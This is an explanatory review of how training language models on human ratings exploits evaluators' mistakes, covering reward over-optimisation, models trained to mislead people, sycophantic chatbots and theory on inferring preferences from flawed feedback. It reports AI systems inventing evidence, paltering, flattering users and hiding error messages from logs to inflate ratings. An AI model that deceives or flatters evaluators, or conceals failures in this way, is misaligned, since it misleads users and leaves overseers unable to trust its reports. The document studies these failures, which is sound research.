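The bell curve makes very large errors extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that evaluators judge 99% of answers perfectly but overrate a random 1% by 10 points, perhaps because those answers contain impressive references the system invented. In a survey, this would raise the average rating by only 0.1 points.

If the developer keeps the best-rated of 10 answers, the expected utility is 1.39, not far below the 1.54 that a perfect judge would achieve. With 100 answers, the expected utility falls to 1.09, because there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is overrated, and an overrated answer almost always gets the highest rating.

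In this example every large error is the same size. If errors are instead heavy-tailed, errors of 10, 50 or 100 points all occur occasionally, and a wider search mostly finds larger errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If errors are thin-tailed and independent of utility, optimising the reward does improve utility. Scores from some existing reward models they examined looked thin-tailed, so the proof shows only what could happen.

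Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because it changes how often the errors occur. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain invented references, which earn a bonus of b, and all its answers are otherwise equally good. If the penalty for straying has strength k, the best-scoring chatbot that training could produce would use invented references this often:

new share = 0.01 × exp(b/k)/(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(b/k))

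With a bonus of 3 and a penalty strength of 1, the share rises from 1% to 17%. Halving the penalty strength raises it to 80%. Training makes whatever scored well more common, whether or not the chatbot intends to fool anyone. A weakness in an evaluator's judgment that affected one answer in a hundred during data collection can then affect most of the answers users receive.

### Over-optimisation

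In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far this kind of training can go before it makes answers worse. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators, because thousands of human judgements at every stage would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked its answers with the gold one.

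The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted these curves:

gold score when choosing the best of n answers = d(a - bd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(a - b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original system, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the gain is gone when d reaches 5. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher peaks.

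Since the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, the experiment measures only the damage from predicting evaluators imperfectly and leaves out the evaluators' own mistakes. A developer who used real people and stopped exactly at the peak would have found the system that people rate most highly, which might not be the most useful one.

In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Other researchers have tried to prevent the fall by training several reward models and trusting an answer only if all the models score it highly. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that this almost eliminated over-optimisation when choosing the best of many answers. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that it helped but did not solve the problem, because the reward models often made the same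 mistakes.

### More convincing, but no more correct

To find out whether training can exploit the weaknesses of real people, researchers need tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reading questions and programming problems. They trained small language models of about 7 billion parameters and asked people to judge output from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

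In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

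The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
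| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all, but people approved their output more often. The share of wrong outputs that people approved, known as the false positive rate, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 points in programming. Evaluators in the first reading experiment ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

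Lower effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading questions with both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on test cases instead of following its logic. In one example, the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

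The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the paper's title suggests, because the reward didn't come from human ratings. The researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgements. The rule therefore imitated a hurried evaluator well, but the researchers had chosen the weakness that training exploited.

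The time limits also made the tasks harder than necessary. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators with three minutes had the full passage but no time to read most of it. Untimed readers could answer these questions reliably, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. Three minutes is still longer than many people spend rating a chatbot.

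Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Satisfied shoppers and misleading claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies shopping assistants that training had made more popular. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. In the paper's simulated marketplace, the assistant knows the features of three products, while the shopper sees only their prices.

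The shopper asks for a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. This table shows how often an assistant built on the language model Llama-3-8b told shoppers that it did:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
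| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating of 5, up 48% from the untrained version. In one conversation, a shopper wanted a television with an OLED screen. The untrained assistant replied that two of the televisions had no listed screen type. The trained one suggested that those two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", typical advantages of an OLED screen, without mentioning that their screen type wasn't listed.

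The assistant seems to have kept the relevant knowledge but stopped using it. Liang and colleagues estimated its belief by giving it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it put on each answer. They then compared these probabilities with its claims to shoppers:

Bullshit Index = 1 - |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that the assistant's claims always match its beliefs or, like a consistent liar's, always contradict them, and 1 means that its claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The probability the assistant gives a multiple-choice answer is a rough measure of belief, but an assistant that had simply become confused about the products would not show this pattern.

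Most of the evaluators in this research were AI models. Liang and colleagues took the trained assistants from an earlier project in which a language model had played the shoppers, so the satisfaction ratings are probably simulated too. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, identified the misleading language. The researchers checked its labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 people. The participants often disagreed about what counted as misleading, but o3-mini matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of participants agreed.

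The increases were also much smaller outside the marketplace. Paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, became 57.8% more frequent in the marketplace but only 7.9% more frequent in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. The marketplace suits this behaviour unusually well because the shopper can't check a claim before rating it. In the earlier project, researchers tried delaying the rating until the shopper knew more about the purchase. Other researchers have studied partly informed evaluators mathematically.

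### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

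An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users rate them 0.3 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone favours the candid answer. Once users' ratings make up more than a quarter of the total reward, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid one.

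Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is valuable because the company knew exactly what it had changed, but it made several changes at once and didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. Sycophancy can also have other causes. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models tended to repeat a user's political views back to them even before any training on human feedback. The quick complaints also show that many people dislike obvious flattery, so a subtler version might have stayed in use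 for longer.

### Thumbs up for conversations that may cause harm

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in ratings of its chatbot, Claude. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used another Claude model to find conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the chatbot might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with its own, or lead them to act against their values. For instance, it might agree with a user who believes their family is spying on them, or write every message a user sends their partner.

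They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations:

| Type of harm | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
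| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's own values | Above average | Well below average |

People gave poor ratings when they recognised that they had done something they regretted. Ratings stayed high when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

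The ratings are low partly because of how the researchers identified harm. They often recognised distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret following the chatbot's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Other users may have regretted their actions days later without returning to change their rating.

These data are observational, so they can't show that the harmful content caused the high ratings. Users choose which conversations to rate, and people who come to a chatbot for reassurance may be easier to please than those who want it to fix a program. The pattern held within different subject areas, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

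A reward model also won't necessarily favour harmful behaviour that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models (its term for a reward model) on 360 artificial requests designed to elicit harmful replies from a chatbot. They generated 32 replies to each request and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting more strongly barely changed the share of harmful replies. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it reflected more than users' immediate approval. Selecting by raw ratings might have increased the share of harmful replies.

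*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an earlier analysis of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, did find that evaluators tended to reward agreement. Whether an answer matched the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the evaluator preferred. This evidence is also observational, but it comes from the kind of data that developers use to train reward models.

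### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Randomised experiments can show whether agreement itself makes people more satisfied. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict that a real person had described online. Other readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. The participants then read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

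People rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. On a scale from 1 to 7, they believed more strongly that they were in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 points in the real ones.

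The imagined conflicts are the clearer evidence of a mistake, because readers had already agreed that the person was at fault. Those readers could be wrong, but their judgment did not depend on how satisfied the participant was. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may well have been right not to apologise.

The comparison is also a problem, because the researchers instructed the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer support to condemnation, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice.

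*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a better comparison. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and one that challenged the user's views. All three followed the same instructions about tone and format. In one experiment, 500 people tried all three in random order, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

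People chose the agreeable chatbot 54.6% of the time, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the agreeable chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation but about the same for practical advice.

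A single reward model trained on these 500 choices would give the agreeable style the highest score. Training the chatbot with this model would then push it towards that style for everyone, including the 45.4% who preferred something else.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which some participants talked to an assigned chatbot every other day. The agreeable chatbot kept getting higher helpfulness ratings than the neutral one, but its users reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with other people. The effect is small and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. It suggests that ratings given after each conversation could miss harm that builds up elsewhere in people's lives.

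These experiments show that agreement raises satisfaction, but none of them trained a chatbot on the participants' ratings. The experiments by Wen and by Liang show that training can teach a model to exploit what raises its reward. A single study that measured both steps with ordinary users would be stronger evidence that training on satisfaction makes deployed chatbots sycophantic.

### What this training has improved

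Training on people's judgements has also made language models much more useful. In the 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. These preferences alone would be weak evidence, since the developers had trained the model to give answers people preferred. But InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text.

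This result is compatible with the failures. GPT-3 often ignored what users had asked for, and almost anyone can see when an answer does that. When most of the differences between answers are obvious, satisfaction is a good guide to utility, and training on it brings large gains. As the obvious faults disappear, evaluators will miss or misjudge a larger share of the remaining differences. The over-optimisation curves rise before they fall for much the same reason.

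Some users may also want agreement and know that they are getting it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community of ChatGPT users. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad ideas or asking the same question in different ways. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or loneliness often sought affirming replies for emotional support.

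A bereaved person who wants comfort isn't wrong to prefer a kind answer to a critical one. Relying on someone else's judgement can also be reasonable, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views, which would include agreeing with a user who is right. The 54.6% who chose that style were therefore not all choosing badly.

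Reddit posts can't show how common these informed users are, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, and the people who wrote them had already noticed it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many other people don't notice flattery. A person who wanted comfort and a person who wanted an honest opinion may both give the same flattering answer a thumbs up, and both ratings will have the same effect on a reward model trained only on ratings.

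## Whether a learner can correct for the evaluator's errors

An algorithm that could distinguish users who want comfort from users who want an honest opinion could give each group what it wants, even if both groups gave the same ratings. It would need a model of the evaluator that allows for consistent errors, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not.

Such a model is hard to find because the algorithm has only people's reports, from which it must infer both what people want and how they translate that into reports.

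### Three explanations of the same choices

Suppose an evaluator called Dana compares hundreds of pairs of answers. Each pair contains a confident answer and a hedged one, and she always picks the confident one. At least three explanations fit her choices:

| Explanation | Value of a confident answer to Dana | Value of a hedged answer to Dana | How she chooses | What a system should write for her |
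|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | -1 | Picks the answer she values more | Confident answers |
| Perfectly anti-rational | -1 | +1 | Picks the answer she values less | Hedged answers |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks confident answers out of habit | Either |

All three predict every choice Dana makes, so a longer record of her choices wouldn't favour any of them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper describes a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner, p, turns the person's reward function, R, into that behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner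 can output π whatever the reward function is.

The proof assumes that the algorithm already knows the person's whole policy, so the problem doesn't come from a lack of data. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in learning rewards. Some are harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Others can be resolved by watching someone in many different environments. The ambiguity about Dana is not harmless, and watching her in more environments wouldn't resolve it. Asking her doesn't help either, because saying "I like confident answers" is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Dana would say it too.

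Guessing wrong can greatly reduce a system's return. Regret is the difference between the best return the system could have got and the return it gets. A system that always writes confident answers has a regret of 2 per answer if Dana is anti-rational, and one that always writes hedged answers has the same regret if she is rational. A system that chooses between them by tossing a coin has an average regret of 1 in both cases, and no strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Without assumptions about the planner, every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function.

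### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It seems natural to do the same with Dana and conclude that she likes confident answers. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

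Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Dana's behaviour is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour can also reproduce it, so together they need about a million characters too. The indifferent explanation comes very close to this minimum, because it consists of that program and a reward of zero for everything. Another explanation gives Dana a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and assumes she pursues that reward perfectly. This is also about as short as possible, but it treats every typing mistake as something she wanted.

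Developers need a different kind of explanation, such as that Dana wants accurate answers, usually recognises them, and overrates confident ones by a certain amount when she is short of time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone doesn't provide enough information for this explanation, because someone has to decide what counts as an error and how large each error is. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for something. An explanation would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

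This part of the argument is a conjecture. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Dana is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the action with the highest reward.

Their result about reversed rewards is firmer. If you put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in any sensible explanation of Dana's behaviour, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only a few characters longer. So even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, the reversed one would be almost as simple.

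Chatbot developers don't worry that users are perfectly anti-rational, and the Bradley-Terry formula excludes that possibility by assuming that better answers are chosen more often. But developers do need to know how much of Dana's preference for confident answers is a taste and how much is a mistake about accuracy. We can't tell from her choices here either, and on this question sensible developers could disagree.

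### Unlimited data and computing power

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In what he called the easy version of the problem, an algorithm has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any situation, and only has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He argued that nobody knew how to solve even this version.

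With such a record, an algorithm could imitate the person perfectly, but it would repeat all their mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs information about which actions were mistakes, and predicting the actions doesn't provide this. A perfect simulation of the Harvard physics students would predict that they feel they learn more from the lecture, but it would not show whether they would still want the lecture if they knew their test scores.

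A common approach is to assume that people pursue a goal with some random noise, then find the goal that best fits their behaviour. More data make the fit more precise, but they also increase the probability the algorithm assigns to a goal that includes any consistent mistakes. A richer model of human error could avoid this, but predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to pick the right one. The most accurate model of a person might be a simulation of their brain, which wouldn't separate their mistakes from their goals.

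This matters most when developers want a system to do better than people. If a system only has to write letters as well as a competent secretary, it can copy good letters without separating the secretary's goals from their errors.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Missing information may be easier to correct for, because a developer can often find out what the evaluator saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator whose systematic errors all come from mistaken beliefs about what the system did.

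In their model, an AI system does something, which produces a history s. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each possible history given that observation. They then judge the observation by the return they expect:

believed return of o = sum over all histories s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true return, the total reward of everything that happened. When the evaluator compares two observations, they choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with believed returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF treats the choice as a judgement of what actually happened. RLHF therefore trains the system to maximise the believed return, given unlimited comparisons and if each history always produces the same observation.

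The evaluator's overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a trained system with a reference system, usually the best one possible:

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained system causes more overestimation on average and has a higher believed return.
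- Overjustification means that the trained system causes less underestimation on average but has a lower true return.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Overjustification is like a PhD student spending an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a system that isn't truly the best, and the best system doesn't maximise believed return, the selected system must show at least one of these behaviours. The proof follows from how the averages are related:

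believed return = true return + overestimation - underestimation

Compared with the best system, the selected system has a higher believed return but a lower true return, so it must make the evaluator overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. The same result applies to DPO, since it also learns from the evaluator's choices.

### Hidden error messages

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics cards. The assistant gets 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also use a command that discards error messages. If this hides a failure, it loses 6 points instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

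The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The table shows two versions of the example. In the trusting version, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. In the suspicious version, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

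| What the assistant does | True return, trusting | Believed return, trusting | True return, suspicious | Believed return, suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | -2.0 | 1.0 | -4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | -3.4 | -2.9 |

The 4.5 is the average believed return of the two logs that the assistant produces equally often when it hides errors. A log with only the drivers has a believed return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 - 6) = -2, and a successful log has one of 11. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, even though showing them has a higher true return. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates the return by 1.5 points on average. RLHF would stop favoring hidden errors only if the evaluator, seeing a log with only the drivers, believed the probability of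 a hidden failure was above 5/6.

A more suspicious evaluator doesn't solve the problem in the other version. Installing CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But the evaluator suspects that the log of a drivers-only installation conceals a failure, and scores it so low that RLHF teaches the assistant to attempt CUDA openly. The assistant then loses 2.5 points on average instead of gaining 1, just to avoid appearing to hide something, which is called overjustification.

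Lang and colleagues also show that these errors would cancel out on average if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves. For instance, an evaluator who knew that the assistant never hides errors would read the short log correctly. These conditions are hard to meet while training is still changing the assistant's behaviour.

### When the true return can be recovered

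RLHF goes wrong in these examples because it assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Suppose the learner instead knows what the evaluator sees and believes. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator's choices then determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and a remaining ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

The learner can recover the true return if zero is the only element that the sets ker B and im Γ share. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs and so doesn't affect the evaluator's choices. The set im Γ contains the returns that can arise by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards over time.

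The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that discards errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have used the command or not. The true reward is 10 either way, but rewards of 0 without the command and 20 with it would have the same average, so the evaluator would make the same choices. A learner that settled on 0 and 20 would teach the assistant to use the command, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

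Another example passes the test. An assistant's task is to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy was installed or that the assistant never tried. Installing NumPy earns 5 points and a failed attempt loses 1. Suppose Python is worth 1 point and an empty log is worth 0.

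The learner can find the value of each outcome in three steps:

1. A log that shows only a failed attempt at NumPy is worth 1 point less than an empty log, so a failure costs 1.
2. A log that shows Python and then a failed attempt at NumPy is worth 0. Without the failure it would be worth 1, so stopping after Python is worth 1.
3. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, they value the ambiguous log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The learner can reverse this calculation to find that Python with NumPy is worth (5.5 - 0.1)/0.9 = 6.

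The learner does not need the evaluator to see the silent installation, but it does need the 90% figure and the assumption that a failure is equally bad whether or not Python is installed.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because an ambiguity remained. In another constructed case, some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, so a correct evaluator model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

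The learner in these tests knew the evaluator's exact beliefs, which no developer will know. Lang and colleagues prove that if the beliefs leave no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about them cause only small mistakes about the return. This guarantee weakens as the evaluator's beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity.

### Beliefs about features

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that they think in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct or clear. The paper illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute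 their approval to grasping the ball rather than to blocking the view.

Their model uses the same values for the features in two different sums:

true return = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

Suppose an evaluator gives 8 points to an answer they believe is correct and clear, and 5 points to one they believe is correct but unclear. Correctness is then worth 5 points and clarity 3. The evaluator also gives 8 points to a third answer that is clear but wrong, because they believe it is correct. A learner that knows about this mistake can work out that the answer deserves only 3 points.

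This correction fails if the evaluator always judges correctness by clarity. They might give 8 points to answers that seem fully correct and clear, and 4 to answers that seem half correct and half clear. The learner can tell that the two features are worth 8 points together, but not how much each is worth. A clear but wrong answer deserves 3 points if correctness is worth 5, but all 8 if the evaluator cares only about clarity.

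Lang and Forré call an evaluator model complete if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. They prove that a model is complete if every combination of features that actually occurs is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator at some point believes are present. A model can therefore be complete even if the evaluator is wrong about many individual answers, as long as their beliefs about different features vary separately. People who treat fluency as a sign of accuracy are especially hard to learn from because their beliefs about the two vary together.

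The method needs a great deal of information in advance:

- which features the evaluator cares about;
- how strongly each feature is present in every result;
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present in everything they see.

In the example, the learner has to recognise that the clear answer is wrong, which the evaluator failed to do. With this method, it then learns only how much the evaluator cares about correctness. That is still useful if an AI system can recognise errors but hasn't learned how to weigh them against other qualities.

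Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of an evaluator's features. They show that a learner can use a substitute model as long as it is complete and can represent every return and every set of ratings the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which might contain the features people use. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and it depends on there being a simple translation between the AI model's features and the evaluator's.

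### What happens when the evaluator model is wrong

Experimental evidence indicates that people's beliefs affect their feedback in the way these theories assume. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 211 people gave feedback on movement through a simple grid world. The researchers first taught participants how the world worked, then used written instructions to change that understanding. A statistical analysis indicated that participants' beliefs influenced their feedback.

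Suppose someone wrongly believes that a robot in a grid world slips on blue tiles, and so prefers a longer route around them. A standard learner would interpret this preference as a dislike of blue tiles or a liking for long routes. The robot would then keep taking the detour even if it had data showing that the tiles were safe. People probably have more mistaken beliefs about complicated systems such as chatbots than about simple grid worlds.

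The evaluator model can also be wrong about what people are judging. When people compare short clips of behaviour, learning algorithms usually assume that they add up the rewards in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

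regret = V(start) - (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the highest return the system could still earn from a given position. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and earns 50 when it arrives. In one clip, it starts 10 steps from its destination and moves 3 steps closer. In another, it starts 2 steps away and moves 3 steps in the wrong direction.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
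|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves closer | -3 | 40 | 43 | 0 |
| Moves away | -3 | 48 | 45 | 6 |

The sums of reward are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the robot that moves closer, which seems much more likely. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned with the regret model led to better behaviour. They also proved that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, while choices based on summed reward are not always enough.

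Using the wrong model of how people judge may not do much damage. In a 2023 follow-up paper, Knox and colleagues studied the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. Treating these values as rewards was not especially harmful once the researchers fixed one problem. The distinction between regret and summed reward also disappears when a chatbot's users compare two complete answers to the same question, because both answers start from the same point and no further reward follows either one. It matters more when people judge unfinished work, such as part of a long programming task.

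Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small error in the model of the evaluator can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, an answer that people choose 99% of the time scores 4.6 higher than the alternative, and one they choose 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 higher. An error of less than one percentage point in the predicted choices therefore changes the gap by 2.3. Near an even split, an error of the same size would change it by only about 0.04.

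Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the evaluator model, and their experiments with simulated and human data supported this result. Under those conditions, improving an evaluator model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. But a model that omits a large bias shared by evaluators has a large error, so the reward could still be far off.

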